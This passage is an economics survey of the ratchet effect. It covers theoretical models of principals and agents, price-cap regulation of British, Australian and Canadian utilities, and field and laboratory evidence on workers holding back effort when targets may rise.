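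### Why the principal cannot ask for half effort

So far, the agent could only work or shirk. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar lets the agent choose any effort from 0 to 1 and proves that, in the first of two years, the principal cannot induce any effort strictly between 0 and 1.

We can see why by changing the example so that effort e lowers the agent's utility by e² and raises the chance of success by 0.25·e. The principal wants an effort of 0.5 in both years and offers the agent R units of utility for each unit of first-year effort. At 0.5, a little more effort lowers the agent's utility at a rate of 1 per unit, so R = 1 would produce the desired effort if there were only one year.

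If the agent secretly works slightly less, it becomes more optimistic than the principal. Ignoring discounting, this is worth 0.0625 to the agent next year for each unit of effort it cuts. R must therefore be at least 1.0625 to keep the agent from cutting its effort.

If the agent instead works slightly more, the principal becomes too optimistic and offers poor terms next year. The agent can quit rather than accept those terms, so they don't deter it from working more. It will refrain only if R is at most 1. No contract meets both conditions. If the principal sets R at 1.0625, the agent works at 0.53 and quits after the first year. If the principal asks for 0.53 at the outset, the same problem arises at a higher level of effort.

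The principal can still induce the highest effort, 1, because the agent cannot exceed it, and the lowest, 0, because the agent cannot go below it. The agent that overworks and then leaves resembles the weak firm in Laffont and Tirole's model, which takes the first-period payment and then quits, but here the agent had no private information when it signed the contract.

The same difficulty affects the ratchet formula derived earlier. If the agent can quit freely, working less changes its payoff at the rate b₁ − δ·k·b₂, or 0.275, but working more changes it at the full rate b₁, or 0.5. The formula therefore describes an agent that would stay in the job even if it turned out slightly worse than expected.

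Bhaskar's proof assumes that the agent can leave after the first year, that the principal leaves it exactly as well off as its outside option would, and that pay can fall without limit after bad results. The last assumption matters because a floor on pay, which economists call limited liability, may leave the agent with a surplus that it could lose if the principal becomes too optimistic. When the floor binds and the cost of effort rises steeply enough, the principal can induce any level of effort. Uncertainty about the agent's outside option can also restore intermediate effort if the uncertainty is large and only the agent learns the option's value.

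With a floor on pay, the ratchet effect can even change direction. Bhaskar calculates three examples.

| Increase in the chance of success from full effort: easy job, hard job | First-year effort if the agent ignores the future | First-year effort if the agent cares about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

In the last row, effort achieves more in an easy job. A principal that thinks the job is easy therefore asks for more effort next year and has to leave the agent a larger surplus to get that effort. The agent gains by making the job look easy, much as if it had career concerns.

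A floor on pay does not help if the agent must choose between full effort and none in the second year. To save money, the principal then sets pay so that the agent is only just willing to work. A slight difference in beliefs can then determine whether the agent works, so intermediate effort in the first year is again impossible except in special cases.

The agent could also randomise between levels of effort. The principal would no longer know exactly what the agent believes, and might then leave the agent a surplus to keep it in the job. Bhaskar found cases in which this fails and left others open. *The ratchet effect* (Bhaskar and Roketskiy, 2023) gives conditions under which the principal can induce randomised effort, and confirms that the principal cannot induce any fixed intermediate level.

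### Longer relationships need steeper incentives

Bhaskar and Mailath return to the choice between working and shirking and extend the relationship to many years. The longer the relationship lasts, the stronger the incentive the principal needs to offer in the first year, even though both sides eventually learn how hard the job is.

In the three-year example, an agent that shirks in the first year starts the second with a belief 0.067 above the principal's. New results then bring the two beliefs closer, so the difference averages 0.063 by the third year. If the terms of each contract stayed the same, the agent's gains from this difference would shrink each year. Bhaskar and Mailath prove for one family of cases that the sum of these gains would stay below a fixed limit, however long the relationship lasted.

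But the second-year contract has to be steeper than the third-year contract, because it must deter shirking in the second year too. Under a steeper contract, the agent gains more from the same difference in beliefs. In the example, this adds 0.004 to its gain, exactly offsetting what it loses as the beliefs converge. Each extra year therefore adds another 0.067 to the incentive the principal must provide at the start.

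The table shows what the principal must offer in the first year. The last column is the extra expected pay that compensates the agent for risk, if its utility is the square root of its wealth.

| Length of the relationship in years | Gap in utility between success and failure | Extra pay for risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 4.53 | 4.82 |
| 10 | 6.40 | 9.60 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 15.00 |

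Bhaskar and Mailath prove that the required incentive grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship when there are two possible results, and also when there are more if a further condition holds. The expected wage grows at least as fast, and exponentially if utility is logarithmic. So in a long enough relationship, it is not optimal for the principal to ask for effort every year.

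The proof assumes that the agent can quit in any year and that the principal can punish failure without limit. But in the example, an agent that has shirked never wants to quit, because it is always more optimistic than the principal. Incentives grow because of the surplus it earns by staying. A floor on pay would change the calculation, since the principal could not keep widening the gap between pay for success and pay for failure by paying less after failures.

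The table assumes that the agent does not discount the future. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the first-year gap would never exceed 6.40, however long the relationship lasted. The problem is also milder when both sides are already nearly sure how hard the job is, because one year's result hardly changes their beliefs. For a relationship of any given length, asking for effort every year is still worthwhile for the principal if the initial uncertainty is small enough.

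Bhaskar and Mailath find that the principal's choice of whether to ask for effort at the start can switch back and forth as the relationship gets longer, so the principal doesn't always wait until near the end to ask for it. In their example, a different principal hires the agent each year and cares only about that year. At an initial belief of 0.65 that the job is easy, the first principal asks for effort if the relationship will last one, two or four years, but not if it will last three or five. The agent profits from its optimism only in years when it can earn a bonus, so a later stretch on a fixed wage makes effort cheaper to induce now.

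### Learning without a decision to quit

*Two-Sided Learning and the Ratchet Principle* (Cisternas, 2018) models a long-lived player and a market in continuous time. Both start with the same belief about a hidden quality, which may change over time, and learn about it from a noisy public signal that the player can secretly push up or down. Cisternas finds what he calls a "learning-driven ratchet principle" and applies it to monetary policy, the management of reported earnings and career concerns.

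Extending the two-year model at the start of this section by a few years shows how learning can produce a ratchet without any change in a contract's terms. With equal variances, one extra unit of output raises the market's estimate of the agent's ability by 0.5. The market then expects 0.5 more next year than the agent's usual effort will produce on average. The shortfall lowers the estimate, so the increase shrinks to 0.33 after the second year and 0.25 after the third. To keep the full 0.5, the agent would have to keep working harder than the market assumes. The market's expectation therefore acts like Weitzman's target, even though nobody sets it.

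Bhaskar explains that his impossibility result does not apply to continuous-time models of this kind because the player varies its action smoothly and has no meaningful option to quit. Working slightly more and working slightly less then have equal and opposite effects on its future payoff, so an intermediate level of effort can be optimal. Such models therefore fit a central bank or an established company, which cannot easily abandon its reputation, better than they fit a worker who can leave at the end of the year.

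## Regulated firms and price reviews

Water companies and electricity networks cannot easily leave the business, and a regulator reviews their prices every few years. Many operate under a price cap. According to *Price and Profit Regulation in Developing and Transition Economies*, governments traditionally tied a utility's prices to its costs, which gave it little reason to be efficient. In 1983 the economist Stephen Littlechild recommended a cap for British Telecom instead, and Britain later applied caps to gas, airports, water, electricity and railways.

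Under a typical British cap, the firm may raise its average price each year by the rate of inflation minus a fixed percentage, X. The regulator sets the starting price and X, usually for five years, so that an efficient firm can cover its costs. During that period the firm keeps what it saves and bears what it overspends. At the next review the regulator resets prices to match the firm's costs. Cowan, in *Price-Cap Regulation*, warns that a cap can tempt a firm to save money by letting quality fall, so regulators usually add quality controls.

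### The value of a saving before a review

Suppose a firm finds a way to cut its costs permanently by 10 a year, and the regulator will base the new prices on costs in the fifth year. The last column of the table shows what the firm would get in the next period if the regulator let it keep every saving for five years.

| Year in which the saving starts | Kept before the reset | Added by a five-year carry-over |
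|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 |

Without the carry-over, a firm that finds the saving in year 5 can keep 10 by making it now or 50 by waiting a year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the 50 is worth 41 today, so the firm waits. It also waits if it finds the saving in year 3 or 4. Waiting from year 5 to year 6 gains the firm 40 before discounting and costs its customers 50, because their lower prices arrive five years later. The difference of 10 is the cost the firm could have avoided in year 5.

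Some savings also need money up front. If this saving cost 25 to make, it would pay for itself in two and a half years, but the firm would lose money by making it in year 4 or 5.

The firm can also pad its costs. If it spends an unnecessary 10 in the year that the regulator uses as its base, its allowance rises by 10 in each of the next five years, so it gets back 50. It can avoid wasting the money by bringing forward maintenance from a later year into the base year, which costs it little more than interest. In Weitzman's terms, the target moves only once every five years, but by the full amount.

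As early as 1988, Vickers and Yarrow predicted in a book that a firm would "favor higher costs when regulatory review is close at hand". Lowry, Hovde and colleagues (2026) quote this prediction in *Report on Spending Patterns and Capitalization Policy*, a study for the energy regulator in Ontario.

### Letting firms keep each saving for a fixed time

A carry-over makes the saving worth 50 whichever year the firm makes it, so the firm has no reason to wait. It can also remove the gain from padding costs in the base year. If the regulator treats the extra 10 spent that year as a loss and carries it forward in the same way, the firm gets 50 in higher allowances but spends 10 on padding and pays 40 in penalties, leaving no net gain. This works only if the regulator does not count the fall in costs after the base year as a new saving.

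Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, pioneered carry-overs, and Australia's energy regulator, the AER, adopted a similar rule for operating costs. The AER's *Proposed efficiency benefit sharing scheme* (2013) gives the example of a firm that makes a saving in the fourth year of a five-year period. The firm would normally keep the saving for two years, but the scheme extends this to six. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, six years of a permanent saving are worth about 30 per cent of its total value, and customers receive the other 70 per cent.

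A firm can undo the scheme by getting the regulator to accept a high forecast for the next period, because it then collects the reward for spending less and receives the money again. It can also gain by recording repairs as investment if it keeps a larger share of any saving in operating costs than it bears of any overspending on investment. Ofwat came to believe that its carry-over for operating costs was strengthening companies' preference for investment. The AEMC's *Total expenditure frameworks* (2017) describes how Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, put both kinds of spending under common rules, known as totex (total expenditure), for similar reasons.

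A simpler option is for the regulator to base new prices on the average cost of all five years. A saving of 10 a year that starts in year 5 then lowers the average by only 2, so the firm keeps 8 a year throughout the next five-year period. Those 40, plus the 10 it earned in year 5, make 50, the same as for a saving that starts in year 1. Padding one year's costs by 10 brings in only 10 later. In 1992 Ellen Pint proposed using several years' costs, and in a simulation by Lowry and colleagues, moving from one year to five increases the value of cost reductions by about 20 per cent.

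The choice of years can also make the ratchet worse. For the rates that took effect in 2018, the Alberta Utilities Commission based each distributor's operating allowance on its lowest-cost year out of four, adjusted for inflation and growth. A one-off saving in that year would have lowered the allowance for the whole next period. Distributors had little chance to respond because the commission didn't decide how it would reset rates until late in the old plan. If it regularly used the lowest-cost year, they would learn to avoid unusually low costs in any single year.

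### Sharing rules and menus

Under a sharing rule, the firm keeps a fixed fraction of any underspending and bears the same fraction of any overspending. This protects both sides if the regulator's forecast is wrong. It also gives the firm the same reward for a one-off saving, such as building a substation for less, whichever year it makes it. But the firm still gains less from a lasting saving the later it makes it. If the firm keeps half, a saving of 10 a year is worth 25 to it if it starts in year 1 and 5 if it starts in year 5.

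Sharing also weakens the incentive to save at all. Lowry and colleagues simulated long-run efficiency gains under different rules. They had to assume what opportunities for saving exist, so the ranking of the rules matters more than the exact numbers.

| Rule | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Prices reset every 3 years | 0.90% |
| Prices reset every 5 years | 1.41% |
| Every 5 years, with half of profits above or below target shared | 1.01% |
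| Prices reset every 10 years | 2.23% |
| Prices never depend on the firm's own costs | 2.71% |

A regulator can instead offer a menu of contracts. In a hypothetical example, a firm may choose a cost target of 100 and keep half of any saving, or a target of 90 and keep all of it. A firm that expects a cost of 70 would earn 15 from the first contract and 20 from the second. A firm that expects a cost of 85 would earn 7.5 from the first and 5 from the second. Only firms that expect costs below 80 choose the tougher target, so each firm selects the incentive that suits its expected cost.

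The regulator also learns from the choice what the firm expects. The firm with a cost of 70 gains 5 by choosing the tougher target, but it will stop choosing it if it expects the regulator to respond by cutting its later allowances by more than 5. Laffont and Tirole's theorem describes an extreme form of this problem.

Lowry and colleagues also simulate giving the firm an option to skip the review in return for a price cut fixed in advance. With five-year plans and a cut of 1 or 1.5 per cent a year, the firm always accepts and behaves as if its prices never depended on its costs. At 2 per cent it refuses, and the option achieves nothing. To set the cut, the regulator therefore has to know roughly how much the firm can save, and it lacks that information.

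### British and Australian rules in 2026

Britain's current price control for gas networks and electricity transmission runs from April 2026 to March 2031. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations overview* (2025) explains that companies share overspending and underspending with customers. Ofgem says it expects these companies' savings to let it set "stretching but achievable efficiency targets" in later controls. It also pays companies for good business plans, partly because the plans give it information it would otherwise lack.

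Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* gives the companies' share as 39 per cent in gas transmission and 50 per cent in gas distribution. According to Oxera's *Depiction of Ofgem RIIO-3 Draft Determinations*, Ofgem first proposed a share of 0 to 25 per cent in electricity transmission, where Britain is building a great deal and costs are hard to predict, down from 33 to 49 per cent in the previous control. In its final decision, Ofgem set the companies' share higher than it had first proposed.

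Ofgem distinguishes between work a company has done cheaply and work it has not done. It ties some funding to specific projects and can return that money to customers if the company does not deliver them.

The water price control for England and Wales covers 2025 to 2030. Ofwat also uses cost-sharing rates, which it adjusted where its cost benchmarks were less reliable, according to its *Response to Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025). It refused to pay twice for some work. The Water Report says that about a tenth of the proposed spending Ofwat cut was for improvements to schemes that customers had already funded.

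Ofwat had to set these prices before the last year of the old control was over, so in December 2025 it corrected the adjustments for that year, using actual results in place of forecasts. WiredGov's *Ofwat publishes final determinations for blind-year adjustment 2024-25* (2025) reports that some corrections apply during the current control and others from April 2030. The *PR24 Final determinations summary* from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains that a company can ask the CMA for a new determination in place of Ofwat's. Five companies did so, and the CMA decided their cases in March 2026.

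Australia has kept its carry-over for operating costs and has a separate sharing scheme for investment. The *CESS Overview* (2025) from Powerlink, Queensland's transmission company, puts the business's share of gains and losses on investment at 30 per cent, roughly matching the reward for lasting savings in operating costs. After a review in 2023, the AER reduced the share to 20 per cent for any underspending beyond 10 per cent of the allowance. It had noticed that 9 of 13 distributors had underspent their allowances by at least 10 per cent, and that 7 of those 9 then asked for over 10 per cent more than they had been spending.

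### Do costs rise before a review?

Bottasso and Conti (2009), in *Price Cap Regulation and the Ratchet Effect*, studied water and sewerage companies in England and Wales from 1995 to 2004, a span of two full regulatory periods. They estimated a cost function that let the pace of cost reduction vary freely from year to year. Companies cut costs faster early in each period and more slowly as the review approached. The ratchet effect predicts this pattern, but the companies all faced their reviews at the same time, so anything else that affected the whole industry in those years could have produced the same pattern.

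British electricity distributors showed a similar pattern in the 1990s. Burns, Jenkins and Weyman-Jones (2006, quoted by Lowry and colleagues) found that operating costs per unit rose, or fell less than in other years, towards the end of each period. At the time, the regulator used costs from the second-to-last year as its starting point.

A German study comes closer to isolating the incentive. Hellwig, Schober and Cabral (2019), in *Incentive regulation*, compared electricity distributors under two sets of rules, one of which gave them a weaker incentive to reduce costs. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in costs between the two groups and so removes lasting differences between them and shocks common to both. Distributors with the weaker incentive concentrated more costs in the year that determined their future prices.

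The difference was about 10 per cent of total cost among the most efficient quarter of firms. The 2018 version of *Incentive regulation* estimated it at about 7 per cent, so the size is less certain than the direction. The published paper, *Low-Powered vs High-Powered Incentives* (2020), interprets the result as efficient firms, which have the most to hide, pooling with less efficient ones. The method cannot rule out some other change that affected only one group in the base year.

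The newest evidence comes from Lowry and colleagues, who collected 2014 to 2023 data on Ontario electricity distributors, including about 45 complete cycles between price resets. They adjusted spending for input prices, customer numbers and peak demand, then compared its growth in the two years before each reset year with its growth earlier in the cycle.

| Spending, complete cycles only | Yearly growth, early years | Yearly growth, last two years |
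|---|---|---|
| Investment, all distributors | −2.2% | +8.0% |
| Investment, small distributors | −2.9% | +11.4% |
| Investment, medium distributors | −2.2% | +3.7% |
| Investment, four largest distributors | +3.7% | −4.5% |
| Operating costs, all distributors | −1.2% | +0.1% |

The increase in investment is statistically significant, but the smaller increase in operating costs is not clearly significant. Investment grew faster late in the cycle in only 26 of the 45 cases. The four largest distributors showed the opposite pattern, but they account for only three complete cycles, and some large distributors had extra investment funding that they had to return if unspent.

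Firms may also do less to cut costs because they doubt that the rules will last. Agrell and Grifell-Tatjé model a firm that thinks a court might strike down a strong incentive scheme and bring back a weaker one. In their model, the firm's effort to cut costs depends on the scheme's credibility and on the firm's type and patience. They test the model with data on 128 Swedish electricity distributors from 2000 to 2006.

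### Strategic delay or ordinary timing

A rise in spending before a review doesn't prove that a firm is trying to influence its prices. After a review, managers often reconsider their plans and retender contracts, so work starts late. British electricity distributors gave this reason for spending heavily towards the end of two successive price controls. The easiest savings may also come first, and storms or new demand can raise costs in any year.

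Ontario distributors were also more likely to raise investment late in a cycle when their profits were poor. They did so in 14 of the 19 cycles in which they earned well below their allowed return, but in only 12 of the other 26. A firm that is short of money may put off investment until it has to act, but it would also gain more than most from a generous reset, so the figures fit both explanations.

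A carry-over should smooth out spending if the only cause of the unevenness is that firms keep late savings for less time. In Australia, the AER found no clear pattern in operating costs after distributors had spent two full periods under its carry-over, but investment was still uneven after the sharing scheme for it began in 2015. All electricity distributors spent less than their investment allowances in the first three or four years of the period, and most came close to them or exceeded them in the last year or two. Britain's carry-over for investment did not change the pattern there. Either the ordinary timing of projects explains much of the pattern in investment, or firms expect a gain from delay that the schemes do not remove, such as a second allowance for the same project.

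Looking at individual projects can help regulators. The Alberta distributor ATCO Electric cut the staff of its overhead line programme by nearly half, kept the savings, and then asked for more money to restore the work. It said it had learned by trial and error how many people it needed. The commission accepted that this could happen but made the company bear half of the proposed increase. It could decide whether customers should pay for the consequences without deciding whether the company had planned the delay.

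### When prices stay fixed for too long

A regulator could strengthen the incentive to save by promising to leave prices alone for longer. But if it has set the allowance 10 a year too high, customers overpay by 50 under a five-year control and by 80 under an eight-year one, and none of that money rewards effort. Ofgem tried eight-year controls and then returned to five-year ones. It said of the longer controls that "some cost allowances were set too high in hindsight". Water customers in England and Wales may have had a similar problem earlier. *Regulatory price performance, excess cost indexes and profitability* finds that price caps began only after 2001 to force less productive companies to remove some of their excess costs to avoid economic losses.

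High profits also make the promise harder to keep. In 2021 and 2022, ATCO Electric and ATCO Gas earned enough above their approved returns to trigger a clause that let the Alberta commission reopen their plans. When the commission asked what efficiencies had produced the profits, the companies could not explain much of them. The commission concluded that they had skipped some projects and benefited from pandemic delays, and it ordered refunds, which ATCO appealed. This approach protects customers, but a firm that makes real savings now has to worry about whether it can prove them.

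Customers can lose even more when the firm decides how long prices stay fixed. American utilities can often choose when to ask for new rates. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, find that utilities time these requests strategically, so the returns that regulators allow rise quickly when the cost of capital rises and fall slowly when it falls. Each extra percentage point of return on equity also leads a utility to own 3 to 4 per cent more capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that the excess cost to American consumers averages $7 billion a year.

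## Evidence from workplaces and laboratories

Regulators review a utility's prices every few years, but a salesperson may get a new goal every month and a tree planter a new piece rate on every block of land. Workplaces therefore give researchers many more chances to observe what happens after a good result. The principal may raise the target or cut the rate of pay, which economists call target ratcheting. Agents who expect this may hold back, which is the ratchet effect. Target ratcheting need not lead to the ratchet effect, because agents may not notice the practice, may trust the principal to leave them part of the gain, or may have other employers to turn to.

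### Do targets rise after good results?

Soviet planning "from the achieved level" used last year's output as the starting point for next year's plan. Igor Birman used the phrase as the title of a 1978 article. Joseph Berliner wrote about the informal organisation of the Soviet firm in 1952 and later coined the term "ratchet principle". The planning rule explains why managers might want to keep output down, but it does not show whether they did so.

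Bojilov and colleagues measured target ratcheting at CCU, the Chilean beverage company, using goals from 2015, when many supervisors still set them at their own discretion. For each supervisor, they estimated how much faster a seller's goal grew after a month in which sales were high relative to the old goal. The average was 0.62, so a seller who beat the goal by 10 per cent could expect the next goal to be about 6 per cent higher than if he had only just met it. Nine in ten supervisors had estimates between 0.11 and 1, so some barely reacted to a good month while others raised the next goal by the full excess.

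A target can rise without becoming harder to meet, because a good result often signals better results in the future. Suppose a division normally earns 100 and this year earns 110. If 60 per cent of such a surprise usually lasts, head office should expect 106 next year. A target of 106 would then be no harder to meet than a target of 100 was before, and a target of 103 would be easier.

Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence*, used this distinction to test for a ratchet effect among executives and other senior managers. They drew on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 that asked managers how difficult their targets were. Targets rose after good performance, as in earlier research, but managers who had done well found their next targets less difficult. Matějka and colleagues therefore reject the ratchet effect in this group. The pattern was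 stronger where successful managers had more private information about the future and where long-term commitments were more credible.

Targets that become easier to meet after success do not rule out a ratchet effect, as the division example shows. Head office raises the target by 0.3 for each extra unit of profit. Successful managers are better off on average because their prospects have improved by more than their targets. But a manager who earned one more unit through effort alone would face a target 0.3 higher without better prospects, and so would still have a small reason to hold back.

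Some principals seem to let agents keep part of the gain from good performance on purpose. Bol and Lill (2015), in *Performance Target Revisions in Incentive Contracts*, examined principals who revise targets every year but only partly take past performance into account, which they attribute to an implicit agreement with the agent. According to Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect*, the data came from banks in one cooperative. The banks had separate boards but shared a compensation system, so that system cannot explain differences between them. Where boards and managers trusted each other, boards limited upward revisions and managers kept working after they had met their targets. This is consistent with the theory, because these managers had less reason to fear that a good result would raise their targets.

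A principal can also rely less on the agent's own past performance. Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila studied five years of targets at a large travel company with hundreds of branches. IESE (2015) reports that they found targets worked best when these reflected how others in similar roles had performed.

### What workers say about holding back

The earliest evidence that agents respond comes from workers themselves. Stanley Mathewson, whose 1931 book quotes the factory worker who never worked at full capacity, concluded that workers restricted output mainly because they feared tighter terms. In 1952, the sociologist Donald Roy described machine-shop operators who held back to avoid worse pay terms later.

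Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, point out that workers in these accounts felt badly treated. Employers often cut piece rates without warning and never raised them. Abeler and colleagues suspect that this gave the shrewder workers a strong motive to explain the danger to the others and organise a common response. If so, the ratchet effect may be easier to see in these early accounts than in other settings.

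There is similar testimony from CCU. Bojilov and colleagues were allowed to see a 2017 document on negotiations with the company, in which union leaders called the goal-setting system a "brake on sales". One seller explained, "I just meet the goals". A union in negotiations has reason to stress the harm a pay system does, though the seller was also describing a choice he made every month. Such testimony is better evidence of why sellers hold back than of how much less they sell as a result.

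### Slowing down near the target

Many researchers have examined the timing of effort for signs that agents hold back. Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos (2011) studied managers of retail stores with annual sales targets. Managers who were on track to meet the target had lower sales in the final quarter, as one would expect if they were avoiding a large surplus that would raise next year's target.

Chance alone can create a similar pattern. Suppose a store sells 100 a quarter on average, and good luck brings its total to 330 after three quarters. Its expected sales in the last quarter are still 100, down from an average of 110, even if the manager's effort doesn't change. An unlucky store with a total of 270 can be expected to rise from an average of 90 to 100. A researcher who compares each store with its own earlier quarters could mistake this reversion to the mean for strategy.

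The current year's bonus can also cause a slowdown. If the bonus stops rising once a manager reaches the target, he has little reason to sell more in December, whatever happens to the target in January. He may postpone a sale so that it counts towards the next bonus. Matějka and colleagues use a dynamic model to show that tests from earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

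The same difficulty affects a pattern in CCU's daily sales. Bojilov and colleagues analysed about 507,000 observations from March 2017 to June 2019, when every seller's goal followed the company formula. They compared each day's sales with sales on days when the seller had reached less than 80 per cent of the monthly goal.

| Share of the monthly goal already reached | Change in daily sales |
|---|---|
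| 80 to 90% | −8.3% |
| 90 to 100% | −11.8% |
| 100 to 110% | −18.1% |
| 110 to 120% | −23.4% |
| Over 120% | −27.0% |

The comparison controls for the day of the month, the month itself, and lasting differences between sellers and product categories. But CCU's commission follows an S-shaped curve that stops rising at 125 per cent of the goal, so a seller well past the goal has little more commission to earn that month. Customers who bought a lot early in the month may also still have full shelves. Sellers probably do hold back, given what they told their union, but these percentages likely overstate how much of the slowdown is due to future goals.

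Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) estimated a structural model of effort for 87 salespeople with quotas. They used data on pay and sales to infer how burdensome sellers found effort, then worked out how a forward-looking seller would spread it over time. Sales above a threshold could change a seller's future incentives, and the timing of effort was consistent with sellers responding to this. As with any structural model, the conclusion depends on assumptions about what sellers understand and how they plan.

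### Comparing agents who face different ratchets

A better test compares people who face different consequences for a good result. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) did this on a large scale with historical data from Russia. They conclude that emancipation made serfs more productive because landlords could no longer respond to high output by increasing serfs' obligations. Emancipation also changed many other things for serfs, so the ratchet effect is hard to isolate.

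Hugh Macartney (2016) studied schools that earned a bonus if their pupils improved enough on their earlier test scores. A high score in a lower grade made it harder to earn a bonus for the same pupil in a later grade. This affected only schools that would still be teaching the pupil, so comparing them with other schools can show whether the higher target discourages teachers. Macartney found lower scores where the scheme gave schools a reason to hold back, but only after adjusting for differences between pupils and schools. He inferred the reduction in effort from school scores, since he did not observe individual teachers' work.

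In 2013, Francisco Brahm and Joaquin Poblete ran an experiment with 53 sellers at CCU, raising the goal in one product category and lowering it in another. Commission depends on the ratio of sales to the goal, so a lower goal raises the commission on each extra sale that month. Sellers whose supervisors did not ratchet moved their effort towards the category with the lower goal, while those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly moved it towards the category with the higher goal. The experiment shows that supervisors' habits affected how sellers divided their effort between products, but it did not measure how much they sold in total.

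Bojilov and colleagues used the reorganisation of August 2016 to estimate the total. The formula replaced the discretion of about 55 supervisors, who oversaw some 320 sellers. The new rule was milder for sellers whose supervisors had ratcheted hard and stricter for those whose supervisors had been lenient. If the ratchet effect is real, sales should have risen more among the sellers who now faced a milder rule.

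Sellers whose supervisor's figure had been one standard deviation (0.34) higher increased their sales by 17 to 20 per cent more. They adjusted within a month, and those without higher education responded about as strongly as the rest. Extrapolating from this, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that ending supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39 per cent, which they treat as an upper limit.

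The first bit of ratcheting seems to reduce sales the most. Bojilov and colleagues divided sellers into four groups by how strongly their supervisors had ratcheted goals. Compared with the group with the mildest supervisors, sales grew by about 62 per cent more in the two middle groups and about 97 per cent more in the top group. These gaps are very large for a change in how goals are set. Average sales rose by only about 10 per cent, or 20 per cent after adjusting for season and location, so the estimates imply that sellers who had the mildest supervisors before the change sold considerably less after it.

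Several checks support the conclusion that ratcheting caused the difference. The supervisors' figures come from 2015 and the sales from 2016 and 2017, so a lucky month cannot affect both. Bojilov and colleagues found no sign that the company moved sellers between supervisors because of their results. They also found no effect among sellers who had worked under the formula all along. However, the estimate for sellers who changed supervisor before the reorganisation is smaller and statistically insignificant. The main result therefore depends on that one reorganisation, which gave about half the sellers a new supervisor but also changed logistics and tasks.

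The response also seems too large for fully forward-looking sellers. Suppose supervisors followed Weitzman's rule, under which a higher goal carries over from month to month. A seller who discounts at 10 per cent a year would have kept about 1 per cent of the commission on an extra sale under the average supervisor, about 3 per cent under one who was a standard deviation milder, and about 5 per cent under the formula. Such small differences could hardly change sales by a fifth. They become large only if sellers look mainly at next month's goal, which an extra unit raised by 0.62 under the average supervisor and raises by 0.25 under the formula. Close to half of the sellers got a new supervisor each year, and those who expected a change soon may have had good reason to ignore later goals.

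### Tree planters without a fixed rate

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, directly changed the principal's commitment at a tree-planting firm. The firm pays by the tree and sets a higher rate for steep or rocky land. Normally the manager inspects a block of land, announces a rate and keeps to it. The planters have private information about how hard the land is to plant, and they would like the manager to overestimate the difficulty.

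The manager chose two blocks and matched each to a similar one that the same planters had worked at a fixed 16 cents a tree. He told the planters that he had not had time to inspect the new block, so they would start at 16 cents. If their average output over the first two or three days was below that on the earlier block, he would raise the rate for all their work on the new one. The planters also knew that the long block was meant to last ten days and the short one about half that. They did not know that they were taking part in an experiment.

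| Trees per planter per day | Short block, 15 planters | Long block, 8 planters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 16 cents | 1,667 | 1,821 |
| Trial days, rate open to revision | 1,566 | 1,246 |
| After the rate rose to 20 cents | 1,910 | 1,650 |

After adjusting for weather, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that the lack of commitment lowered output by 266 trees a day on the short block and 572 on the long one, or about 16 and 31 per cent of output under the fixed rate. (They also report 39.6 per cent for the long block, which comes from dividing 572 by the constant in their regression, 1,443 trees.) As the theory predicts, planters held back more when they had longer to benefit from a higher rate.

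Holding back cost planters little because the manager also paid the higher rate for the trial days. On the long block, a planter who had been earning $291 a day made about $249 a day during the trial and $330 a day afterwards. Holding back for three days cost about $127, which the planter recovered in just over three days at the new rate.

But a planter could not gain much by slowing down alone. The manager looked at average output, so on the long block one person planting 80 fewer trees lowered the average by only 10. A fall of this size suggests that the planters cooperated. On the short block, almost all of the reduction came on the second day, after they had had an evening to talk.

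The planters' behaviour after the trial does not fit the model. Once the rate was settled, they earned 25 per cent more for each tree and, in the model, had no further reason to hold back. Yet on the long block they planted fewer trees than they had at the old rate. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that they may have feared trouble if a sudden jump in output revealed that they had held back during the trial, or that they may have been aiming for a certain daily income and eased off once they reached it.

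The experiment covers only five trial days, and each comparison is between different days on different land, so something particular to those days could account for part of the fall. Shearer (2022) found a similar response among 27 planters, who slowed down when the firm might cut an unusually generous rate after seeing high earnings. Bojilov and colleagues put the reduction in both studies at around 20 per cent.

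### A warehouse where almost nobody slowed down

The largest field experiments found almost no ratchet effect. Abeler and colleagues worked with a firm whose warehouse staff collect goods for online orders. Each worker earns a bonus that depends on output divided by a target rate. For 40 weeks, the firm randomly assigned its new recruits, 1,294 in all, to one of two groups. Both groups faced the same targets in their fourth to sixth weeks. One group knew that their targets for the next three weeks would be the average of their own speed in this period and the speed of experienced workers. The other group's later targets did not depend on their performance in this period.

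For someone working at about the target speed, the link to later targets offset nearly half of the bonus for extra output. Yet workers who faced the link were only 0.1 per cent slower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 per cent slower to 1.0 per cent faster. Introducing the bonus had raised output by about 12.5 per cent, so warehouse workers do respond to money. Abeler and colleagues used such responses to estimate how much workers disliked effort, and calculated that a rational worker would have slowed down by at least 5.5 per cent.

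A second experiment, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months. Each month, everyone's target was the average speed of a randomly chosen group in the previous month. Members of this group worked about 1.0 per cent more slowly than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect seemed to grow slightly over time, but not reliably. This experiment is a weaker test of whether workers understood the scheme, because each member of the group had little influence on the average.

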